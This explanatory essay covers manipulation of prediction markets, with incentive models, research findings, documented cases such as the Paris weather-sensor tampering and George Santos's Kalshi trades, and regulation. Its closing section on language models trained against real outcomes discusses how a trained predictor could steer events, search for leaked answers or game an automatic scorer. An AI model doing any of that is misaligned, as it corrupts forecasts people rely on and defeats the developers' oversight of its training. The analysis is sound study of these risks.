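People use "manipulation" for three different things. Suppose a software company runs a market on whether its next release will be late, and one of its engineers buys contracts that pay if it is. She might be trying to raise the price to alarm her managers into dropping a feature she dislikes. This is *price manipulation*, and she may not mind losing money on the contracts. She might have seen a long list of unfixed bugs, in which case she is trading on *inside information*, which makes the price more accurate. Or she might then work slowly to make the release late, which is *outcome manipulation*, a form of steering.

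Much of the research concerns prices. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on the platform Manifold, each large enough to move the price by 5 percentage points. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to move. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders with a stake in a decision that depends on the price. Such traders can damage the forecast under some conditions, but less so if everyone knows about the stake.

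Price manipulation can also change the outcome if people act on the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one very rich trader has a biased view. That trader shifts the price temporarily, and the shift lasts longer if others copy the market. If voters respond to the price, the trader might affect the election, but Smart and colleagues regard that link as unproven.

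### When steering pays

Suppose the release has a 40 percent chance of being late and the engineer could raise this to 90 percent by working slowly. She holds N contracts, bought at price c. Let q be the chance without steering, d the amount by which she can raise it, and k what steering costs her. Her expected profit is

- without steering: N(q − c)
- with steering: N(q + d − c) − k

Steering is worthwhile when N × d is greater than k. The purchase price c cancels out, because she has already paid it.

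Suppose she buys 2,000 contracts at 40 cents. Steering then adds 50 cents per contract to her expected payout, or $1,000 in total. If steering carries a 1 percent chance of losing a job she values at $50,000, its expected cost is $500, which leaves her a net expected gain of $500. With fewer than 1,000 contracts, the expected cost of steering would exceed what it added to her payout.

Position limits work by keeping N small. Smart and colleagues report that the platform PredictIt had a limit of $3,500 per market as of 2025. A dollar limit restricts bets on unlikely events least, because those contracts are cheaper and a trader can buy more of them. At 50 cents, $3,500 buys 7,000 contracts, and making the event certain adds $3,500 to their expected value. At 5 cents, it buys 70,000 contracts, and making the event certain adds $66,500, provided the trader can find that many for sale at that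 price.

Some newer platforms have far higher limits. In 2024, Kalshi announced that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. If a trader spent that much on contracts at 50 cents each, every percentage point by which she could raise her chance of winning would be worth $2 million. A drawback of low limits is that a trader who reaches the limit can't move the price all the way to her own estimate of the probability.

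In a thin market, where little money changes hands, a trader can easily move the price but can earn little by steering the event. Suppose the engineer trades with a program that pays $1,000 times the reduction in Brier loss. If she raises the market's probability from 0.4 to 0.9 and then makes 0.9 the true chance, she expects to earn 1,000 × 0.5² = $250, which is less than her $500 cost. The small payoff is only weak protection, though, if steering is nearly free.

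Events under one person's control are the most exposed to manipulation, because d can be close to 1 and k close to zero. If people bet on whether a speaker will use a certain word, the speaker can decide the result at no cost, so even a hundred contracts would make it worth doing. A voter with a one in a million chance of deciding an election would need a million contracts for her vote to raise her expected winnings by one dollar. A bet that depends on one thermometer is also highly exposed, because one person could tamper with the thermometer even though nobody controls the weather.

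### When other traders expect steering

One objection is that if other traders expect the engineer to delay the release, they will charge more for the contracts, and she will have nothing to gain.

Suppose they think there is a probability s that she will steer, and price the contracts accordingly at c = q + sd. Her plan to buy and then steer is profitable only if

N × d × (1 − s) > k

If the other traders think the chance of steering is one in five (s = 0.2), the price is 50 cents and her expected profit falls from $500 to $300. At s = 0.5, the price is 65 cents and her expected profit is zero. So traders protect the market by anticipating manipulation when they know who has influence and which outcome she will bet on, and can adjust the price before she buys.

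Raising prices on suspicion gives much less protection if the trader is anonymous or bought her contracts before anyone suspected her. Once she held 2,000 contracts, she would gain by steering even if she had paid 90 cents for each, because N × d would still exceed k. A high price can stop her from buying, but it gives her no reason not to steer after she has bought. A program that follows a fixed scoring rule doesn't raise its prices on suspicion.

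Suspicion of steering can also make the forecast less accurate when no one is steering. If the other traders assume a one in five chance that the engineer is steering the outcome, but the engineer isn't trading, the market price implies a 50 percent chance of a late release when the actual chance is 40 percent.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, show that manipulation can persist even when everyone expects it. In their model, all traders know that each of them can influence a company project, and the price accounts for all the manipulation. People still trade because they start from different opinions. Optimists buy contracts that pay if the project succeeds, and pessimists buy contracts that pay if it fails. Each trader then tries to bring about the outcome that pays them. Much of this effort is wasted because the two sides offset each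 other.

The efforts of traders who push an event in opposite directions need not fully cancel. Suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of success at 50 and 10 percent, which in this model gives a price of 25 percent. The optimist works to raise the chance of success and the pessimist works to lower it, each until the cost of a little more effort is proportional to the gap between their own estimate and the price. The gaps are 25 and 15 points, so if costs rise with the square of effort, the optimist works five-thirds as hard as the pessimist. Three-quarters of their combined effort cancels, and the rest raises the chance of success.

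The optimist works harder because the same effort changes a probability more when that probability is near 50 percent. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when two traders are equally cautious, the net effect of their efforts raises the event's probability if the price is below 50 percent and lowers it if the price is above. Competing traders therefore make the event harder to predict, whereas a lone predictor scored by the Brier loss gains by making it easier to predict.

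### A market whose traders decide the result

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study a case where two people, Alice and Bob, decide the whole outcome. The game has two stages:

1. The market's probability starts at 0.5. Alice trades first and moves it to a new value. Bob may then trade, but there is a known probability π that he doesn't.
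2. Both vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the votes, v, which is 0, ½ or 1.

Each has a private opinion, also 0 or 1. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes for his honest opinion. Anyone who has traded votes for whatever pays best. Under the Brier version of the market scoring rule, the payoffs are

- Alice: (0.5 − v)² − (Alice's price − v)²
- Bob, if he trades: (Alice's price − v)² − (Bob's price − v)²

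Voting costs nothing, so k is zero and a trader with any position has an incentive to steer the outcome. If Alice raised the price, her best vote is 1, whatever Bob does. Bob can infer her vote from her trade, so if he trades, he knows v once he has chosen his own vote, and he sets the price to exactly v.

| Alice's price | Bob's payoff if he votes 1 | Bob's payoff if he votes 0 | Alice's payoff after Bob's best vote |
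|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

If Alice moves the price too far, Bob earns more by voting against her. At a price of 0.75 he earns the same either way, and in equilibrium he votes with her. If Bob is certain to trade, Alice therefore chooses 0.75 (or 0.25, if she wants both to vote 0). Together they take the maximum the program can lose, and Alice gets three-quarters of it. Under the logarithmic rule, her share is about 68 percent.

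In this equilibrium, Bob's private opinion has no effect on his vote, and Alice may vote against hers. The final price is still exactly right, so anyone who judged the market by its accuracy would think it had worked perfectly.

The result changes if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob's honest opinion is 1. If π, the probability that Bob does not trade, is above about 0.954, she sets the price at her real expectation of the outcome, which is 0.86 when π is 0.97. If π is lower, she sets it at 0.75. A 5 percent chance that Bob will trade is enough to stop her from forecasting honestly.

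Chakraborty and Das call the second case collusive, because Alice leaves Bob a share of the profit in return for his vote. When Bob will probably stay out, her choice looks more like insurance. At a price of 0.86, she would lose about 0.13 if he took part and voted against her. By stopping at 0.75, she avoids that loss but makes slightly less profit if he stays out.

People who can affect the outcome of a market but don't bet on it therefore make its prices more informative. When Bob is likely enough not to trade, Alice has to forecast how he will really vote, and her price can even reveal her own private opinion. A longer version of Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* adds other voters who never trade. Bob's best vote then depends on his own opinion again, so prices reveal more of what the traders know.

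The model leaves out much that would restrain real traders. Its traders lose nothing and risk nothing by voting against their opinions, and the program keeps paying people who have fixed the result. Still, some real arrangements resemble the model. Chakraborty and Das mention Augur, a platform where the people who vote on what happened can also bet on the question.

### Students who rated their own instructors

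An earlier experiment tested nearly this situation. In 2010, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues ran markets on ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which they described in *Instructor Rating Markets*. Anyone at the institute could trade with virtual money, and 198 people did. About every two weeks, students rated their instructor, and each contract paid the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Several classes had only three to five raters, and the website showed how many ratings had counted, so students could work out how much influence they had. The most successful traders could win prizes of up to $150.

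The researchers looked for groups of raters who gave a class the same rating and each made at least 1,000 units of virtual money from that class in the same period. In one fairly clear case, three students sold contracts on a course, rated it low and together made about 9,000 units. They controlled 20 percent of the payout, so they could lower the payout by 20 points by rating the instructor 0 instead of 100. Some pairs of raters made smaller profits, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate.

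Most markets had no such case. Across the seven computer science classes, the market's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the university's official evaluations, where students had no bets to protect. This is good evidence against widespread false ratings, although seven classes are too few to rule out small distortions.

Inside information and steering are also hard to tell apart in the trading records. When the price lay between the last rating and the next one, students in the class traded towards the next rating 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for outsiders. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the students brought new information to the market. But a student who bet against an instructor and then gave a false low rating would also have traded towards the next rating. The comparison with official evaluations makes it more likely that the students were trading on inside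 information.

The students had both the incentive and the ability to steer the outcome, but most apparently didn't. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the students may not have noticed the opportunity, or may have cared more about giving honest feedback than about prizes. Neither explanation would necessarily hold for larger stakes, or for a system trained only on its score.

### Making harmful steering unprofitable

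One remedy is to make manipulating the event cost a trader more than it earns. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who choose each week whether to work hard on a project and also bet on its success. If the costs of working hard and loafing differ by an amount within a certain range, both employees report honestly and work as they would have without the market. If the costs are equal, they may lie and loaf. Even within that range, good work isn't guaranteed, since employees who find hard work unpleasant would loaf with or without a market.

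Another remedy is to change how forecasters are paid. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies *principal-aligned* scoring rules. Under such a rule, a forecaster never gains by making things worse for the *principal*, who pays for the forecasts and cares about the outcome.

For a yes-or-no event, the bonus that Damani and colleagues gave language models for correct answers is enough to remove the incentive for sabotage. If the company wants the software to ship on time, it pays the engineer 1 if that happens, and subtracts her Brier loss whether or not it does. An honest forecast of q then earns q² on average. If she cut the chance of shipping on time from 60 to 10 percent, her expected Brier loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, but her expected reward with the bonus would also fall, from 0.36 to 0.01. With any bonus smaller than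 1, she could still gain by sabotage at some very low chances of success.

Shi and colleagues find that the overpayment needed for this protection grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of forecasters. An ordinary market under the Brier version of the scoring rule, starting at 50 percent, costs the company at most 0.25 however many people trade, because the company pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. But some of those traders profit if the project fails. To remove the incentive to make it fail, the company must give every forecaster a stake in success. Under the bonus rule, it would pay a total of 40 to forty forecasters who correctly expect success.

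The principal must also be able to state which outcome they prefer. Shi and colleagues extend the analysis to principals who are unsure of their preferences and to forecasters who can take only certain actions. The payment still covers only what the contract measures, so an engineer rewarded for shipping on time might ship software full of bugs. She could also place a larger bet on failure somewhere else.

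Hudson's competing predictors avoid the extra expense because their adjusted scores add up to zero, but that design addresses a different problem, in which the principal chooses an action after reading the forecasts. Hudson proves that, with a suitable decision rule, zero-sum scoring can make honest forecasts the best strategy even for actions the principal doesn't take. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that in the setting of Shi and colleagues, the principal only observes what happens and pays. The forecasters are the ones who might act, and competing forecasters who disagree still have a stake in the outcome.

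A principal-aligned rule is also a poor fit for a public election forecast, because whoever pays for the forecast would have to choose which candidate the forecasters should want to win.

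## Recorded cases in prediction and betting markets

Several people have been accused of profiting from bets on events they could influence. The evidence against them ranges from a regulator's formal findings to guesses on a weather forum. Changing an event, falsifying the record of it and learning about it early are different acts, though news reports often group such cases together.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

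Polymarket lets people bet on real-world events, including the highest temperature in a given city each day. Until April 2026, it settled its Paris temperature bets using one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April, the station's reading suddenly rose by about 4°C and then fell back. It jumped again on 15 April. The temperature that day had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and dropped to 16.9°C, but then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Each jump set that day's highest reading. No neighboring station recorded anything similar, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

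NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader with the account name xX25Xx who staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398. The profit was 180 times the stake, so the contracts must have cost little more than half a cent each. They were cheap because the trader was betting that 18°C would *not* be the day's high and bought them after the afternoon peak had passed, shortly before the jump. The bet was 20 times larger than the account's usual one. The trader later deleted the account.

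Press reports give different sums for the affair. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, put the winnings at $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April. Ta Nea adds these to get $34,000. NPR's $21,398 is probably a more exact figure for the 15 April win, which would bring the total to about $35,400. The $1.4 million figure is what all bettors staked in total on the Paris temperature over the two days.

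The reports also disagree about who won and how. Ta Nea credits both wins to one user, but the other reports don't connect the two. Kennedy and colleagues say that the winner on 15 April bet on a high of 22°C, while The Straits Times, citing Polymarket's data, describes a bet against 18°C. A tamperer would have needed to control the reading quite precisely to win the first bet, but only to push it high enough to win the second.

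Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. The offense carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work for Météo-France, told The Straits Times that the data had been manipulated, and Ta Nea reports that he thinks a heating device near the sensor was the likely cause. A second meteorologist found the readings hard to explain without deliberate interference.

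The well-known hairdryer story has much weaker support. Users of online forums suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter, partly as a joke. By early May, the security expert Schneier (2026) stated as fact in *Hacking Polymarket*, without evidence, that gamblers "are taking hair dryers to weather sensors". Tampering seems likely, but nobody has established what device the tamperer used or whether the winning bettor was the tamperer. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have been arrested or charged. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers in July to block the platform, but that order doesn't establish what happened at the airport.

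If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the recorded temperature without changing the weather. A daily maximum is unusually easy to manipulate because one false reading is enough. The same brief spike would have moved the day's average temperature by only about a tenth of a degree. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget, another airport, without reversing the payouts. Critics pointed out that the bets still depended on a single source. If the platform used the median of five stations, a tamperer would have to heat at least three of them. The choice of source also matters outside gambling because developers use temperature questions to train forecasting models.

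Tampering with a record to win a bet can harm people who have no stake in the bet. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* explains that airports use temperature readings to calculate takeoff distances and climb rates, and to decide whether planes need frost treatment.

Once an event has happened, bettors can still try to influence how it is reported. An Israeli journalist says that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. According to Schneier, they threatened him because the story was being used to verify an event that people had bet on.

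### George Santos and the State of the Union

Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, ran a market on who would attend President Trump's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. George Santos, a former congressman expelled from the House of Representatives in 2023, was one possible guest, and he traded the contract on his own attendance. Traders could buy a "yes" contract, which paid $1 if he attended, or a "no" contract, which paid $1 if he didn't, so anything that raised the price of one lowered the price of the other.

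The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, described George Santos's posts and trades in an order. The table follows the summary in *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump.

| Date | What Santos posted | Price afterwards | What he traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–22 February | | | Bought "yes" contracts |
| 22 February, early | Asked whether to wear a serious suit or "a bedazzled one" | "Yes" rose sharply within hours | Sold all his "yes" contracts at a profit |
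| 23 February | Called the trip "a nightmare" and suggested that weather might cancel the address | "Yes" fell substantially | |
| 23 February, hours later | A video insisting that he would attend | "Yes" rose again | Began buying "no" contracts about 40 minutes later |
| 24 February | Said that he was watching from an airport television | "No" rose significantly | Sold his "no" contracts at a profit |

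Grigera Naón (2026), in *Kalshi CEO clashes with disgraced former Congressman George Santos*, reports that the "yes" trades made roughly $3,500. Santos then spent more than $8,500 on over 23,000 "no" contracts, an average of about 37 cents each. When someone asked online whether he planned to attend, he answered "I am", although he no longer had a flight or a train to Washington. Such assurances helped him by raising the price of "yes", which let him buy "no" for less.

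George Santos made $17,569.98 on his Kalshi trades, according to NOTUS's *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*. He agreed to give up that money, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off all CFTC-registered exchanges for three years in a settlement announced on 31 July. Four weeks later, Kalshi banned him permanently and set its own penalty of $71,356. That is four times the profit of $17,839.57 given in Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), which is slightly higher than the NOTUS figure, perhaps because Kalshi counted trades from 2 February instead of 12 February.

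Akin Gump calls this the CFTC's first enforcement action alleging manipulation in a prediction market. The CFTC found that Santos traded a contract "where he could influence the outcome of the underlying event" and knowingly made misleading statements to move its price. It added that he acted "willfully or, at the very least, recklessly", according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026). Santos neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has ruled on them. His lawyer says Santos meant to attend, that winter storms prevented him, and that he bought "no" contracts once he realized he couldn't get there safely. The Justice Department said on the day of the settlement that it was not investigating him, according to Reuters' *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission fines George Santos for alleged manipulative trading*.

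The CFTC's findings describe price manipulation by someone who had control over the event, but the agency does not seem to have found that Santos missed the speech in order to win the bet. With 23,000 "no" contracts, he stood to be about $23,000 better off by missing the speech than by attending it. Two days earlier, when he held "yes" contracts, he would have gained by attending. But his travel plans had already fallen through when he was telling people he would be there, so he could have profited just by hiding that he would probably miss the speech.

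### One pitch at a time

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz. Some betting platforms let customers bet on a single pitch, such as on its speed or on whether it will be a strike or a ball (a pitch that misses the strike zone and that the batter doesn't swing at). The prosecutors allege that Clase fixed 18 pitches for gamblers between 2023 and 2025, that Ortiz fixed two in 2025, and that the gamblers won at least $460,000.

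Both men have pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remained unproven as of 3 December 2026. The jury began deliberating on 2 December, after a trial of about a month. Associated Press' *Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz* (2026) reports that the foreperson told the judge the next day that the jurors had reached an impasse, and the judge told them to come back the following Monday.

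A single pitch is an attractive target because one player controls it. To fix a whole game, gamblers would probably need several players to let their team lose. In WVXU's *Pluto* (2026), the sports commentator Terry Pluto imagines a gambler's proposal to a pitcher: he would throw one ball at the start of an agreed inning, then pitch normally, and nobody would get hurt. Teammates are also unlikely to notice. A former Guardians catcher testified that he had seen nothing suspicious about the disputed pitches, and Pluto recounts that he hadn't known people could place such bets.

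A fixed pitch is hard to prove because pitchers throw balls all the time, often deliberately, to tempt a batter into swinging at something he can't hit. Ortiz's lawyer told the jury that his client's two disputed pitches were "just baseball", according to KSL's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz called 'cheaters'*.

Clase's lawyer asked why a star would risk a fortune for a few thousand dollars. Clase was due to earn $6.4 million in 2026, and the alleged payments were $5,000 or $10,000, according to Pluto. A pitcher who took $5,000 for one pitch would lose money on average unless the risk of forfeiting that season's salary was below about 1 in 1,300. The lawyer's argument is fair for someone who weighs the risks carefully, but it is weaker for someone who thinks there is no risk or who does it partly for a friend.

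It also omits that bribery splits the break-even calculation between two people. The gambler holds the bet and the pitcher controls the event, and neither could profit much alone. The gambler can offer the pitcher any amount up to the full expected winnings, so the large gap between $460,000 and the payments shows only that the alleged price was low.

The defense says that the gambler at the center of the case, Enoc Peña, was guessing. According to Clase's lawyer, Peña and his associates lost more than 200 bets on Clase's pitches, while Peña boasted of inside information to sell to other gamblers. We can't infer much from the number of losses without knowing the number of wins and the odds. Peña could have guessed on most pitches and known about a few in advance.

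Prosecutors say that Clase agreed to tell his friend what kinds of pitches he would throw. He supplied inside information if he revealed a pitch he was going to throw anyway, but he steered the event if he threw a ball because somebody had bet on one, and the pitch and the winning bet would be the same in either case.

### The soldier who knew

In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces soldier, over bets on Venezuela. The Spokesman-Review reports that he had helped capture the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and that he allegedly used classified information to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. The CFTC brought a parallel action. As of August, Akin Gump still described the claims in both cases as allegations.

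Van Dyke is accused of misusing secret information. He took part in the operation, so he may have had some influence over whether it succeeded, but nobody claims that he changed it to suit his bets. The United States would presumably have carried it out even if Polymarket had never existed.

The same comparison helps sort the other cases. Without the bets, the Paris sensor would probably have shown a high of about 18°C, and Santos would probably still have missed the speech. The pitches are harder to classify, because a pitcher who agrees to throw a ball might have thrown one anyway.

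If a soldier trading on secret information made a market's forecast of Maduro's fall more accurate, the traders would still not have influenced the event itself. The trading could still do harm, because a sudden rise in the price could warn the target of a raid.

Two cases involve the alleged use of inside information. Gabriel Perez, who operated President Trump's teleprompter, used advance notice of speeches to bet on which words Trump would say. He gave up more than $100,000 in a settlement and paid another $65,000, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. The CFTC has also accused a Google engineer of trading on unpublished search data before the company released its annual rankings.

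US law treats such traders differently from Santos. Akin Gump explains that insider trading involves misusing information in breach of a duty to its source. Santos was trading on his own travel plans, so he breached no such duty. If an assistant had learned about the cancelled flight and traded on it, that might have been insider trading. The CFTC therefore had to rely on its power to punish manipulation, and his misleading posts provided the evidence.

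### Rules against betting on what you can influence

Kalshi's own rules are simpler and much stricter. Rule 5.17(z) bars anyone with direct or indirect influence over a contract's outcome from trading it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Kalshi doesn't have to show that the trader used the influence, lied to anyone or knew anything secret.

Read literally, this rule would stop every voter from betting on an election in which they can vote. In the cases on record, Kalshi has applied it to people with far more influence. It has suspended at least five political candidates, for three or five years, for betting on their own races. Laurie Buckhout, a Republican congressional candidate in North Carolina, told NPR, "I bet on myself. Literally." Such a bet gives a candidate another reason to try to win, which she was already doing. Betting on her own defeat would be a greater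 worry, because she could guarantee it by dropping out. The rule covers both kinds of bet, so the exchange doesn't have to determine a candidate's motives.

The equivalent rule for an outcome-scored predictor would be not to score it on any event it could influence. That works only if someone can identify those events beforehand. Kalshi's rule covers indirect trading and indirect influence, but Kalshi has the same problem identifying anonymous helpers and friends of friends.

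In an enforcement advisory issued on 25 February 2026 and republished by Mondo Visione, the CFTC reminded exchanges that federal rules give them an independent duty to keep audit trails, watch trading and enforce their own rules. The law firm Katten notes that the advisory came as Kalshi disclosed two cases of traders who allegedly knew the result in advance, because they either controlled it or learned it before the public did. The CFTC said such conduct would probably break federal law as well as the exchange's rules.

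New regulations have moved more slowly. In April the CFTC's chairman, Selig (2026), told a House committee that the agency had asked for public comment before it considered new rules for prediction markets. In September the agency warned exchanges that bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation, and said that exchanges must address this risk before they list the contracts (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). Such a warning is better aimed than a limit on all large bets because it focuses on events that one person can easily decide.

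The United States also hasn't settled who will enforce the rules. Several states want to regulate these markets as gambling, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether states can do so. The Paris bets were placed on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which US regulators don't supervise.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

The known cases can't be used to estimate how often bettors who could manipulate an event do so, because they include only the manipulation that somebody noticed.

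In Paris, Hallali had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings in the weather because his company certifies insurance that depends on the station's readings. The temperature reading then jumped by 5°C on a cooling spring evening, at that station only. A more patient tamperer could have warmed the sensor slightly in the afternoon, when the temperature was already close to 19°C. Contracts against 18°C would have cost more then, reducing the profit, but hardly anyone would have questioned the reading.

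Santos was also easy to catch because the contract had his name on it, he announced his plans in public, and the exchange that held his account was watching for this sort of trade. NPR reports that criminal cases over inside information on these platforms have mostly begun with referrals from Kalshi or Polymarket, so the list of defendants depends heavily on what the two companies look for. Fox Sports' *Ex-Guardians Pitchers Emmanuel Clase, Luis Ortiz Begin Federal Fraud Trial* reports that baseball's league office also contacted federal law enforcement when it began investigating unusual betting. A fixer who kept the bets small might never have been noticed.

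Suppose investigators had confirmed five cases of steering. The true total would be about ten if they catch half of all cases, but about 5,000 if they catch one in a thousand. We could not tell from those five cases alone which total is closer.

Counting suspicious bets can also overstate how often people steer events. A contract that costs half a cent should win about once in 180 tries by luck, and people place many long-shot bets, so a huge payout is weak evidence of cheating. The Paris bet looks suspicious because it coincided with a reading that meteorologists couldn't explain. Kalshi's disciplinary record would also be a poor measure of steering, since the exchange punishes people for trading while they have influence over an event, whether or not they use it.

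We also don't know how many people could have steered an event and chose not to. For example, any pitcher in the league could throw a pitch outside the strike zone on request, and any invited guest could skip a speech. In the classroom markets at Rensselaer, where researchers could see which students had influence, most of those students apparently didn't use it.

Penalties also complicate comparisons between people and trained predictors. The CFTC and Kalshi together demanded about $106,000 from Santos, roughly six times his profit. Counting only money, such a scheme would be profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught were below about one in six, and the risk of prison or a ruined career would lower that threshold. These penalties would not deter a predictor whose only objective is its score, unless its developers found the manipulation and lowered the score.

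Researchers could better estimate how often manipulation occurs by checking all events of a given type instead of waiting for suspicious ones. For temperature bets, they could compare each weather station's readings with its neighbors' every day and see whether unexplained jumps are more common when a lot of money depends on the reading. For baseball, they could compare pitches that attracted unusual bets with similar pitches that didn't. Either method could detect manipulation that nobody had reported, but not if its effect was too small to stand out from ordinary variation.

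## Language models trained on real-world forecasts

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on the outcomes of real events. Most used questions that had already resolved, so no forecast could change the answer. At least one group has used questions that were still open.

### How the training works

The model reads a question, writes its reasoning and ends with a probability. It usually does this several times per question, and the attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Once the outcome is known, a program scores each attempt. The most common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the average for that question. It then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

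Suppose four attempts forecast 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and the reward is minus the Brier loss. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Training reinforces the 80 percent attempt most, because its reward is 0.26 above average. If the event doesn't happen, the order of the rewards reverses, and training reinforces the 20 percent attempt most.

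A single outcome is a noisy training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) gives the example of a die that lands on six. The right forecast for a six was 1/6, but that training step gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100 percent. To test the effect of this noise, Levy took school math problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and rewarded the model against one random outcome drawn with that probability. In one run, the model did almost as well as when it was rewarded against the true answers, but in another, with different draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

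The original version of GRPO also divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance and two attempts forecast 70 and 90 percent. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.08 higher if the event happens and 0.32 lower if it doesn't. These differences cancel out on average, since 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.2 × 0.32, so training should favor neither forecast. But the division makes both differences count equally, and the 90 percent forecast scores higher four times in five, so training pushes the model towards it.

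Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where 39.3 percent of their model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent with the division, compared with 7.9 percent without it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Predictors that steer events often exaggerate too, so a forecast of 100 percent could come from either steering or the division.

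### Questions that have already resolved

Four projects trained models to forecast events that were already over when the model forecast them. Turtel and colleagues gave their model news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also supplied dated news. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. Ye and colleagues had their model search an archive of dated news and forecast each event on several dates.

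| Project | Training questions | Reward | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 that a language model wrote from news | −(p − y)² | Fell from 0.215 to 0.190 (OpenAI's o1: 0.202) |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 generated from news | Logarithmic score | Fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on Metaculus questions |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | 1 − (p − y)² | 0.254 after training (Claude Opus 4.5: 0.256) |
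| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, forecast on 3,965 event-dates | Minus the Brier loss | Fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

(The projects used different test questions, so the rows aren't comparable. The last row also uses Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.)

Outcome training clearly improves forecasts, though a lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions could easily be chance. People betting on Polymarket, with a loss of 0.151, were still better than any model Turtel and colleagues tested.

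None of this training could have rewarded steering, because every outcome was settled before the model produced its forecast. *Future-as-Label* describes outcomes as outside the model's control, which is correct for this training setup. Before training began, a separate language model determined each outcome from later news, without seeing the forecasts. The paper states that it did not evaluate post-deployment feedback loops.

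Turtel and colleagues trained their model on questions about past events, in a way that resembled live forecasting. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, and received the outcome only after making its forecast. When they let a model see the questions again, it learned the answers instead of learning to forecast.

Even when outcomes are already fixed, a model that can search may look for the answer instead of working out a forecast. If a search returns even one page from after the forecast date, training rewards that search. To prevent this, Afifi and colleagues filtered searches with a list of blocked sites, a date check, and a second language model that judged every result. Their model made 2.25 searches per attempt after training, down from 3.8, so it doesn't seem to have learned to look for leaked answers.

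On the larger dataset, part of the reward that Turtel and colleagues gave their model came from an automatic scorer that read its text, subtracted points for gibberish and could add points for a good explanation. The model could in principle have raised this part of its reward with explanations that merely looked good. People could also tamper with some of the recorded outcomes. The test questions included whether London's highest temperature on a certain day would be between 37 and 38°F, and a model trained on such questions learns to predict the temperature the thermometer will record, including any effect of tampering.

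### FutureWorld

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the models' own forecasts of events that hadn't happened yet. They believe their training environment, *FutureWorld*, is the first open one of this kind.

Each day, a program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to check. About 2,047 remain on an average day, and the program keeps 500, chosen to balance subjects and limit near-duplicates.

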